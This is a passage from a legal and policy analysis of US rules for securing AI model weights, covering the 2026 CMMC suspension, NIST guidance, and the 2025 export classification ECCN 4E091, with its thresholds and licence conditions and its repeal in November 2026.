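There may have been too few assessors. Poireault (2026) reported in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* that the department expected roughly 80,000 companies to need an outside assessment. CSIS counted 633 certified assessors in late 2025, or about one for every 126 of those companies. GAO found that the department's plans only partly addressed outside factors that could keep the program from meeting its goals. Few assessors are likely to have examined a large AI cluster, so an AI contractor might have had particular trouble finding a suitable assessor.

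On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II and all later milestones. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), its announcement, attributed the decision to compliance costs that it said were driving innovative companies out of defence work. A task force was to review the whole program within 60 days. The duty to protect CUI did not change, and in the meantime the department would enforce SP 800-171 Revision 2 through self-assessments and some government-led checks.

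Under the suspension, program managers had to remove requirements for an outside assessment from open solicitations, but they can still require Level 1 or a self-assessed Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* found that the purchasing rules still contained the 2028 date in September 2026. Under those rules, program offices decide contract by contract whether to require a CMMC level through 9 November 2028. From the next day, the CMMC clause applies whenever a contractor's systems will handle federal contract information or CUI.

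According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments by September, and over half of the respondents supported the pause. Companies also complained that agencies marked CUI inconsistently. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted the program to rely less on point-in-time assessments. That would suit AI clusters, whose hardware and software can change a great deal during the three years a certificate normally lasts. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

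A contractor that takes on CUI weights in December 2026 should therefore expect to score itself against Revision 2 and report the result. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* notes that a self-assessed score of 88 is enough for conditional status if the remaining gaps qualify for deferral. A contractor can still hire an outside assessor voluntarily. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most companies in an October survey were still pursuing Level 2 certification or already held it. The survey came from Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, so the respondents may be more committed to certification than contractors in general. Without an outside assessment, an agency has to rely mainly on the contractor's own account of how well it protects the weights.

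### Rules written for AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security measures for the AI it acquires. The section defines that AI to include source code, development methods and a trained model's numerical parameters (its weights). Coverage depends on whether the department acquires the AI, so the framework could protect weights that nobody has designated as CUI.

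The framework must cover insider threats, supply chain weaknesses, tampering, and the theft or exposure of AI systems. Congress told the department to build on existing standards, including NIST's publications and CMMC, and then to put the requirements into its purchasing rules. It also asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026. On 9 June 2026 the CMMC scoring rules still covered only SP 800-171 and the selected parts of SP 800-172. The suspension a month later complicated the work because the department now had to extend a program it was also reconsidering.

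NIST is preparing a set of control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects and adapts security controls from SP 800-53, the federal catalogue from which NIST also derived SP 800-171. The concept paper of August 2025 proposed overlays for using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The last is the most relevant to a company that trains its own models. In January 2026 NIST released an outline of the overlay for predictive models as a draft for discussion. Even a finished overlay would be voluntary for a private company unless a contract or regulation required it.

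NIST's most specific advice on weights is in SP 800-218A, its July 2024 publication on developing generative AI securely. It recommends that developers keep weights apart from training data, give each person and program as little access as possible, and monitor closed-weight models for leaks. For greater risks, it suggests encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. Developers can follow this advice now, but it counts toward CMMC only where SP 800-171 or SP 800-172 already requires the same measures.

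## Applying the 2025 export classification for model weights

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, unless a published model had matched them. Exporters were to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. An exporter who followed the rule would have classified the model first and then, if the entry covered the weights, looked for permission to send them abroad.

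### Counting the training operations

The entry, which was the law, applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations "or more". An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. In parts of its preamble, the explanation that comes before the legal text, BIS instead described the threshold as "more than" 10²⁶. A law firm's summary, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, repeats that wording.

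The count included the first long training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. BIS illustrated the method with a single network layer of N weights. Running one piece of data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations.

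For a language model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the same formula gives 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the entry would apply. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. For those models, N would presumably be the number used per token, since only operations required for training were counted.

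Developers also had to count some of the operations behind training data generated by another model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model.

A company might train a small model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text written by its larger closed model. If the larger model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 10²⁴ to write the text, the small model's total is 1.11 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If the larger model were open-weight, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵. BIS did not explain this provision in the preamble, but it would have stopped a company from passing a large model's abilities to a small one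 and exporting the small one freely.

The wording also seems to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task. Producing those attempts can take more computation than learning from them, so a developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would have reached 10²⁶ operations sooner than estimated with the simple formula.

BIS chose training operations as its measure because they are a reasonable proxy for performance. It pointed to a consensus that, for a given architecture, more computation produces a better model. Developers also set a computing budget before they start training, so they could have known in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold. BIS accepted that better measures of capability might appear and said it would consider them.

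BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because controlling weaker models would have achieved little. Companies already stored those models all over the world, and foreign developers offered their own. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about that many operations, to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. Although BIS wrote about "dual-use" models in the preamble, the entry applied regardless of a model's purpose, so a weather model above the threshold would have needed a licence just as a chatbot would.

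### How published models moved the threshold

Two notes to the entry set exemptions based on X, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer than X operations. A model made by training a published model further was exempt if the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of X, whichever was higher.

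The preamble gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10²⁵. With that figure, the limit would start to rise when X passed 8 × 10²⁵, because the allowance is a quarter of that. With the figure in the legal text, the limit starts to rise when X passes 10²⁶. The exemption for closed models also begins to matter when X passes 10²⁶, because until then any model trained with fewer than X operations is already under the basic threshold.

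| X | Closed models that needed no licence | Extra training allowed on a published model |
|---|---|---|
| **5 × 10²⁵** | Below 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| **10²⁶** | Below 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| **2 × 10²⁶** | Below 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| **4 × 10²⁶** | Below 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| **10²⁷** | Below 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

If X is 2 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is controlled, but one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ is not, even though it is well over the basic threshold.

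The allowance for further training, by contrast, was based only on the operations added. Suppose a company starts from a published model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations when X is also 9 × 10²⁵. It can add 2 × 10²⁵ and export the result freely, although the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵, it exceeds the allowance and the entry covers the new weights. A company that started from a much smaller published model could exceed the allowance without the entry covering its weights, provided the total stayed below 10²⁶.

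X was the number of operations needed to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published training methods. Exporters had to judge capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If a secret technique had reduced the computing used to train that model, X would be higher than the model's own count, because everyone else would need more operations to match it. X could rise over time, but BIS provided that it should not fall as methods improved.

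In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption for closed models probably had little or no effect at first. Open-weight models improved a great deal over the next two years. Any release that took the lead could have raised X, and because the note did not distinguish between American and foreign models, a Chinese company could have freed American closed models from control by publishing a better open-weight model.

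The effect of the strong open-weight models of 2026 on the threshold would have depended on how much computing other developers needed to match them. If the best of them took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match by published methods, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. A company could also have spent 10²⁶ operations on further training of a published model, as many as the original threshold allowed for an entire model. But open-weight developers often publish their methods along with their weights. If a new method let anyone match the leading model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, releasing that model would not have raised the threshold, however well it scored.

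The exemption therefore compared models by the computing used to train them, although BIS described it in the preamble as covering models "less powerful" than the best open-weight one. A developer with better private methods could have trained a closed model more capable than anything published with fewer than X operations, and exported it without a licence. A licence could still have been required for a worse model if its developer had trained it inefficiently and gone over X.

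To establish that a closed model was exempt, an exporter could classify the model itself or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. If it classified the model itself, it could rely on any published guidance from BIS or any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If it asked for a ruling, the general procedure was for BIS to tell the applicant whether an entry on the control list described its item. The rule named no benchmarks and gave no value for X, so an exporter without official guidance would have had little choice but to ask.

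BIS exempted closed models below X because it saw no reason for anyone to steal them. It did not control open-weight models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies have built some of the best translation tools on them. The government would keep watching the risks and decide later whether to act.

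A developer could therefore lawfully publish the weights of its most powerful model worldwide, including in China, but needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a customer in India.

### Licences and partner countries

Exporting weights covered by the entry required a licence for every destination. The requirement also applied to reexports, which go from one foreign country to another, and to transfers to a different user within the same foreign country. BIS wanted worldwide coverage because Chinese companies had reportedly bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the chip rules did not reach. It considered the risk greater for weights because they are easy to copy.

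BIS would presume that it should deny a licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners:

- **Europe:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- **North America:** Canada

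BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had acted to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. India, Israel, Singapore and several European Union members, including Poland and Austria, were not on the list.

BIS justified its strict policy of presuming denial by the danger of even a single diversion, and argued that the policy would also ensure consistent scrutiny of every application. The second argument is weaker, since officials can examine applications closely without starting from a refusal. The preamble is inconsistent about which applications the presumption covered. One passage applies it to all of them, while another describes a presumption of approval for partner destinations. The legal text set a presumption of denial only for recipients based outside the partner group and stated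 none for the others.

Many transfers to companies from partner countries would not have needed a licence application at all, because BIS created an exemption called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). No other licence exception was available for these weights. It had three conditions:

1. The recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States or a partner country.
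2. The recipient was not located in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.
3. The facility storing the weights met a set of security requirements.

The recipient's headquarters therefore mattered more than the location of the servers. The same exception covered advanced chips, but on narrower terms. According to a law firm's alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, a company receiving chips had to be both located and headquartered in partner countries. The broader terms for weights fit BIS's view that American developers needed copies abroad to serve foreign customers well.

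For a controlled model belonging to an American developer, the main cases come out as follows.

| Where the weights go | What the developer needed |
|---|---|
| **The developer's own data centre in Virginia** | Nothing |
| **The developer's own data centre in Brazil** | Exception AIA, with the security requirements |
| **A Japanese company's data centre in Japan** | Exception AIA, with the security requirements |
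| **A Brazilian company's data centre in Brazil** | A licence, with denial presumed |
| **An Indian company's subsidiary in Japan** | A licence, with denial presumed |
| **An American company's data centre in China** | A licence; the preamble, though not the legal text, presumed denial |

It is less clear whether the exception would have applied if an American developer had kept ownership of its weights but stored them on a Brazilian company's servers. The first condition depended on the entity "obtaining" the weights, which could mean the developer, the server company or both. A cautious developer would have asked BIS before relying on the exception.

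Weights required little paperwork. Companies receiving chips had to sign a certification, which for large orders went to BIS, but the legal text did not require one from companies receiving weights. Exporters had to keep records of their use of the exception but did not have to notify BIS before the weights left the country, so the government might not have known where copies were.

### The security requirements for storing weights abroad

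The requirements came from Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, a set of guidelines for data-centre companies that BIS approves in advance to receive advanced chips. The exception for weights included three of the supplement's 19 paragraphs (14, 15 and 18). These paragraphs applied to any facility that stored controlled weights under the exception, whether or not BIS had approved the company.

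Paragraph 14's general standards required the data centre to follow the federal SP 800-53 catalogue at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, that program's strictest level. The facility also had to treat weights as information whose loss, alteration or unavailability would cause the highest of three levels of harm. Both requirements are one level above the usual standards for CUI. On paper, the export rule therefore required more protection for a company's own weights in London than the Defense Department normally requires for a contractor's CUI.

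Nine other named controls from the catalogue also applied, including a security operations centre, continuous guards and tests in which people try to break into the building. The server room could not have windows. The site also needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Parts of the building had to follow Defense Department construction criteria for rooms that hold classified intelligence, although the weights were not classified and no one needed a clearance to work there.

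An outside assessor had to confirm compliance with the SP 800-53 controls every year, and BIS could see the result. The assessor had to be FedRAMP-accredited and have certified at least one FedRAMP High provider. CMMC certificates, by comparison, normally last three years.

Paragraph 15 dealt with AI in particular. It required companies to follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems securely, keep logs of how people used their models, and store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used.

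The most unusual requirement limited how fast data could leave. The company had to review every interface that could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and determine the output rate each one needed for its legitimate purpose. It then had to monitor each interface's output and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully checked programming interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

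For a model with one terabyte of weights, the six-month limit (about 15.8 million seconds) works out to about 63,000 bytes per second, or half a megabit per second, which is far slower than a typical home internet connection. A chat service answering a few hundred people at once could exceed it. The requirement would therefore have affected most commercial deployments, but those services already return only answers. It would have mattered more for internal tools, where an engineer might otherwise copy the full weights in minutes. SP 800-171 contains no comparable limit.

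Paragraph 18 required the company to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and to run a program for detecting insider threats. The company had to check anyone entering the site unescorted against American sanctions lists. It also had to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or an embargoed country, or for an organisation on certain American restricted lists. Someone who had worked for an ordinary company from one of those places could still get access after further checks on continuing ties.

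These checks were based on a person's past employers, whereas the deemed export rule depends on citizenship and immigration status. A Chinese citizen who had worked only for French companies could pass, while an Australian who had once worked for a Chinese city government could not, at least on a literal reading. The company did the vetting itself, without a government background investigation, and paragraph 18 did not require it to check a person's debts.

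Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 had a compliance date of 15 January 2026, later than the rest of the rule. For the eight months before then, exporters could have used the exception without their facilities meeting the requirements of those paragraphs. BIS gave extra time for only these three paragraphs, which suggests that it expected few data centres to meet them already. The Commerce Department had stopped enforcing the entry by January 2026.

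### Weights trained abroad on controlled chips

A foreign company could have avoided a control on American exports by training its model outside the United States. To prevent this, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. Such rules extend American export law to items made abroad with American technology or equipment.

The rule applied if the weights met the terms of ECCN 4E091 and the company had trained them outside the United States with advanced chips, servers or related equipment subject to the EAR. It did not matter who owned the data centre or whether any American had worked on the model. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. It also considered a diverted model equally dangerous wherever it was trained.

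If a French company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on such chips near Paris when X is 2 × 10²⁶, the weights are subject to American export law as soon as they exist. The company can move them to a German firm's data centre under Exception AIA if the facility meets the security requirements. The same conditions apply if it transfers them to another company in France. To sell a copy to an Indian bank, it must apply to Washington for a licence and should expect a refusal.

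BIS wrote the rule to cover weights that someone had trained further or compressed after the original training, so the French company could not have removed its model from American jurisdiction by finishing the work on uncontrolled hardware. But the rule would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction. It would have become less effective as China and other countries learned to make their own advanced chips in quantity.

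### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Training inside the United States raised a different problem. A company from outside the partner group could set up an American subsidiary, rent chips from an American cloud provider and train a powerful model there. Delivering the finished weights to the subsidiary would not be an export, because both the provider and the subsidiary were in the United States. But the subsidiary could then send them to its parent in seconds.

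BIS responded by adding red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists circumstances that should make an exporter suspect a violation. The red flag applied when a cloud provider helped to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the 18 partners. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be guilty of aiding and abetting an illegal export.

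Red flag 28 did not forbid the training, and it depended on the customer giving an honest answer. A provider would also have needed to know roughly how many operations a customer's project would take. It could estimate that from the number of chips and the length of the rental, but not if the customer divided the work among several providers. The rule was stricter overseas, where foreign companies that received advanced chips under Exception AIA had to agree not to rent them to customers from outside the partner group for training controlled models.

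### What the rule left alone

The rule's largest gap was domestic storage. A developer that kept its weights in the United States exported nothing, so it needed no licence and did not have to meet the security requirements. If a developer with a data centre in Virginia opened a second in Canada, the Canadian site needed FedRAMP High, guards and yearly inspections, but the company could choose its own security for the Virginia site. An intruder who stole the weights from Virginia would have committed a crime, but the developer's poor security would not have violated the rule. The gap follows from the legal authority BIS used, which covers exports, reexports and transfers in foreign countries.

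The rule also left customers free to use controlled models over the internet. BIS wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced AI through apps and APIs while the weights stayed in secure locations. It told approved data centres that it would restrict this access abroad only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing resources in the United States.

Access of this kind lets a foreign developer collect a model's answers and train its own model on them. The rules for counting operations partly addressed this. If the answers were unpublished and accounted for more than 10 percent of the new model's training operations, the developer also had to count the operations used to train the original model. Weights trained that way on American-controlled chips could fall under ECCN 4E091 even if the new model was small. The developer could have avoided this by publishing the answers first,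 and BIS would have had trouble finding out what data a foreign company used. In June 2026 the government did restrict access to one company's models, by a different legal route.

The last major exemption covered foreign employees. The licence requirement for deemed exports did not apply to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country. The preamble extends the exemption to anyone such a company employs, but the legal text is narrower and would probably have left out short-term contractors and visiting researchers. BIS gave no separate reason for the exemption, but a licence requirement would have disrupted the American developers whose lead BIS wanted to preserve.

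The exemption covered citizens of China and other embargoed countries, regardless of where they had worked before. An engineer who had left a Chinese government laboratory to join a Californian developer could have worked directly with the weights in San Francisco without a licence. Paragraph 18 would have barred the same engineer from walking unescorted through the company's data centre in Canada.

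## What happened to the classification and what export law still covers

ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS never enforced it. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Control List has had no entry for model weights, so a developer that wants to send weights abroad has to consult the EAR's general rules. Those rules restrict some recipients and uses but do not require the recipient to keep the weights secure.

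### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release, two days before exporters had to comply with it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department promised a formal notice of rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

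The Commerce Department "announced" a rescission in the press release on its website, but "initiated" one in a PDF version dated a day earlier. "Initiated" was more accurate, because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an old one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only started that process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, all about advanced chips. It did not explain what would happen to the control on weights. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed this out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, and thought the control might disappear or return in another form.

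BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said in the government's published agenda that it planned to rescind "portions" of the 2025 rule, so it was unclear whether the weights control would be among them.

### Whether a press release could suspend the rule

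In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove it by a special procedure.

GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935. It found that the rescission planned in the press release was only a first step, so Congress had nothing to review yet. It also found that the order not to enforce, from the same press release, was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

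Commerce had argued that the order was not a final action, citing a court case about when someone can sue an agency. GAO replied that the right to sue is separate from Congress's power of review. In any case, the order was final because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described it as a draft.

Commerce also argued that agencies may choose how to enforce the law. It cited earlier GAO decisions finding that changes in immigration enforcement did not need to go to Congress. GAO said those cases were different because the immigration laws had continued to determine people's rights and duties. Commerce, by contrast, had suspended licensing and reporting duties for every exporter, and had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

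The distinction is not sharp. GAO had also exempted a student-loan policy that suspended penalties for late payment, reasoning that the payments were still due and the relief would end after 12 months. The export rule's requirements also stayed in the regulations, but the Commerce order differed from the loan policy in that it had no end date and the department was acting as though the rule no longer existed.

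The decision did not require BIS to enforce anything. In an alert on the decision, the law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. If Congress had received it, Congress could have ended the non-enforcement policy by passing a resolution of disapproval and either getting the President's signature or overriding a veto.

### What companies had to decide in the meantime

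Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a later administration could in theory pursue exports that this one ignored.

Suppose a developer sold a copy of a controlled model to a bank in India in June 2025. The regulations required a licence, and the developer could expect a refusal, but BIS had announced in a press release that it would not enforce the requirement. The government would have until June 2030, during the next presidential term, to bring a case. The developer could argue that it had relied on the press release, which would be a strong defence, though no court has tested it.

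Other companies could also be liable under General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. A cloud company that hosted the bank's copy of the weights might have broken that rule if it knew how the bank had obtained them.

A cautious developer could keep its controlled weights in the United States, or send them only to sites that met the conditions of Exception AIA. The second option became more expensive on 15 January 2026, when the exception's security requirements formally took effect. Even a developer that ignored the rule would still have been wise to keep its count of training operations, in case it later had to show that a model was below the threshold.

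When BIS set the 2025 rule aside, model weights had no older rule of their own, and it was unclear which older rules applied to chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for chips still covered companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

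### The repeal of November 2026

BIS removed the weights control in a rule about remote access to chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applied immediately and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. In the rule's summary, BIS presented the repeal as a formality that completed what it had announced in May 2025. Its press release (2026), which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, does not mention weights.

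According to Gayed, BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 and its licence requirement, the foreign direct product rule for weights, red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights". BIS also deleted licence exception AIA, along with the security requirements for weights stored abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept two provisions on chips: a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide scope of an older foreign direct product rule.

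The new controls are also on chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.

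These controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on rented American chips. They would do much less to stop someone from running a stolen model, because a model with one terabyte of weights fits in the memory of about 16 H100s, far below the threshold.

The new rule only partly replaces red flag 28, which concerned American cloud companies that trained powerful models for foreign customers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes ECCN 4E091 as an attempt to close a loophole, because the chip rules did not cover cloud services. BIS now restricts the chips in overseas data centres directly. Red flag 28 would have applied to a foreign company that rents chips inside the United States and takes the finished weights home, but the new control applies to chips that are exported or change hands abroad.

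### The dispute over worldwide controls

The 2025 control could raise security standards where American law otherwise has little force, which gave its supporters a stronger argument than the danger of a leak alone. American developers want servers near their foreign customers, and foreign data-centre companies want the business. BIS could use that demand by making security a condition of the licence exception. King & Spalding quotes BIS's aim that the most advanced weights be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". The control also applied worldwide, which kept buyers from using foreign subsidiaries to get around it.

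Critics thought the whole 2025 rule was too broad and would weaken the American position it was meant to protect. In Morrison Foerster's summary of their case, the restrictions would discourage other countries from adopting American technology, and competitors would supply them instead and catch up. Commerce adopted much the same view, telling GAO that the rule would have seriously harmed industry. Partner governments also protested.

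Most of these objections were about limits on chips, which affected far more sales than the control on weights did. Supporters could reply that ECCN 4E091 covered only a few models, was lenient toward partner countries and did not restrict online access. A hospital in Poland, which was outside the partner group, could still have used an American chatbot as before.

The critics' best reply is that such a narrow control could not protect much, because a thief could target the copies in the United States, where the security requirements did not apply. But securing only the foreign copies still removes some opportunities for theft, and the United States has less power to investigate a break-in at a foreign site.

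Views also differed on how to get partners to cooperate. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the administration might use new restrictions as leverage in trade and other negotiations with individual countries. For example, the United Arab Emirates was outside the 2025 partner group, but in July 2026 BIS (2026) gave it more favourable treatment under the export rules, citing the country's commitment to effective export controls. Bilateral deals can secure promises from a foreign government that a general regulation cannot. But they take time, cover only the countries that negotiate, and allow security to be traded for something else.

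Nobody ever had to comply with the weights control, so there is no record of what it would have cost or whether it would have prevented a theft. The case against restricting chip sales to most of the world is better supported than the case against requiring guards and encryption for a handful of models. BIS could have repealed the chip limits and kept a version of the weights control, and it has not publicly explained in detail why it did not.

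### The general rules that can still cover weights

Unpublished weights in the United States are probably still subject to the EAR, even without their own entry on the control list. Items subject to the regulations but not on that list are designated EAR99. They can go to most destinations without a licence, but not to some embargoed countries, to many companies on American restricted lists, or for certain uses.

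The table compares a developer's legal position under ECCN 4E091, if BIS had enforced it, with its position in December 2026. It assumes that the developer owns a general-purpose model the old entry covered, that the weights now count as EAR99, and that no BIS letter applies to the company.

| What the developer does | Under ECCN 4E091 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stores the weights in its own data centre in Brazil** | Exception AIA, with the security requirements | Ordinarily no licence |
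| **Sells a copy to a bank in India** | Licence, with denial presumed | Ordinarily no licence |
| **Sells a copy to a Chinese retailer with no known military ties** | Licence, with denial presumed | Ordinarily no licence |
| **Sells a copy to a company on BIS's Entity List** | Licence | Usually a licence |
| **Sends a copy to a customer it knows is designing missiles in China** | Licence | Licence |
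| **Stores an encrypted backup in Germany and keeps the only key** | Not an export | Not an export |

The Chinese retailer is the most surprising case because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but its export regulations do not ordinarily stop a developer from selling a Chinese company a model trained on those chips. This gap may matter little, since developers have commercial reasons not to sell their best weights to anyone.

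The classification matters more after a theft. Under ECCN 4E091, sending stolen weights out of the country without a licence would have been an export violation in itself. If the weights are EAR99, prosecutors may have to rely on laws against computer intrusion and trade secret theft, unless the thief sent the weights to a restricted recipient or for a prohibited use.

#### End uses and end users

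Part 744 of the EAR is the broadest of the remaining controls because it does not depend on the control list. It requires a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows the item is intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in particular countries. As Morrison Foerster explains, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring the evidence.

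BIS applied this idea to AI in May 2025. It warned that training models for customers based in embargoed countries could support military intelligence or weapons programs, and that a chip exporter who knew of such training should investigate further. The warning concerned chips and services used to train models, but the same reasoning would cover a developer that gave finished weights to a Chinese laboratory despite signs that the laboratory worked for military intelligence.

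Part 744 may also require a US person to get a licence before providing "support" for these uses. Support can include a contract, a service or employment. An American engineer who helped a foreign intelligence agency install a model could break the rules even if the weights had never been in the United States.

BIS can also use Part 744 to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, and in June 2026 the government used a letter to restrict Anthropic's models.

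The main limitation of these controls is that they cover only what a developer does knowingly. They give a developer a reason to check its customers but not to protect its servers, because if a hacker steals the weights, the developer has not knowingly sent them to anyone.

Chip licences can also carry conditions on model weights. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed the policy on licences for certain chips bound for China. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters have to verify restrictions on cloud services, including limits on transferring model weights. These limits are tied to the exported chips, so they do not protect an American developer's weights stored elsewhere.

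#### Technology, software or neither

While the rule was in force but unenforced, lawyers disagreed about whether weights were controlled. In 2025 Morrison Foerster called the rule "now-rescinded", but in May 2026 Pillsbury said it was still law and that exporters should assess covered weights under it. The repeal settled that question but reopened an older one about what weights count as under the EAR.

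The regulations define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so they do not fit this definition well. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. Nobody can run a model without its weights, which supports treating them as technology. But technology usually means knowledge that helps a person make or operate something, such as the knowledge in a blueprint or a manual, and no engineer learns to operate a model by reading its weights.

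BIS classified model weights as technology in 2025, but it also added a definition of them. One could read the addition as confirming that weights already fell within the regulations, or as evidence that the existing definitions were not enough. BIS has since deleted both the entry and the definition.

If weights are software in machine-readable form, the deemed export rule does not apply to them, and a developer can share them with any employee in the United States. If they are technology, the rule applies, but it rarely requires a licence for anything classified as EAR99. If they are neither, most of Part 744 cannot apply to them, and only its limits on support by US persons would clearly still apply. This last reading is the hardest to defend, since the EAR are meant to cover nearly everything that leaves the country.

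A specialised model may fall under an export-control entry written for something else. If a company trained a model on controlled designs for chip-making equipment and the model could reproduce them, the weights might count as a copy of that technology. The entry would then determine which countries and employees could receive the weights. As with models trained on CUI, it is hard to tell how much of the original material they contain.

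#### Encrypted transfers and remote use

Part 734's exemption for end-to-end encrypted transfers applies only if the encryption complies with FIPS 140 or is at least as effective. That is looser than the CUI standard, which requires FIPS-certified products. The exemption does not cover files that someone intentionally stores in Russia or an embargoed country.

End-to-end encryption also means that no third party has the key. A developer that encrypts a backup in Virginia and stores it with a German cloud company meets the test if it keeps the key to itself, but not if the cloud company manages the key, as cloud companies often do by default.

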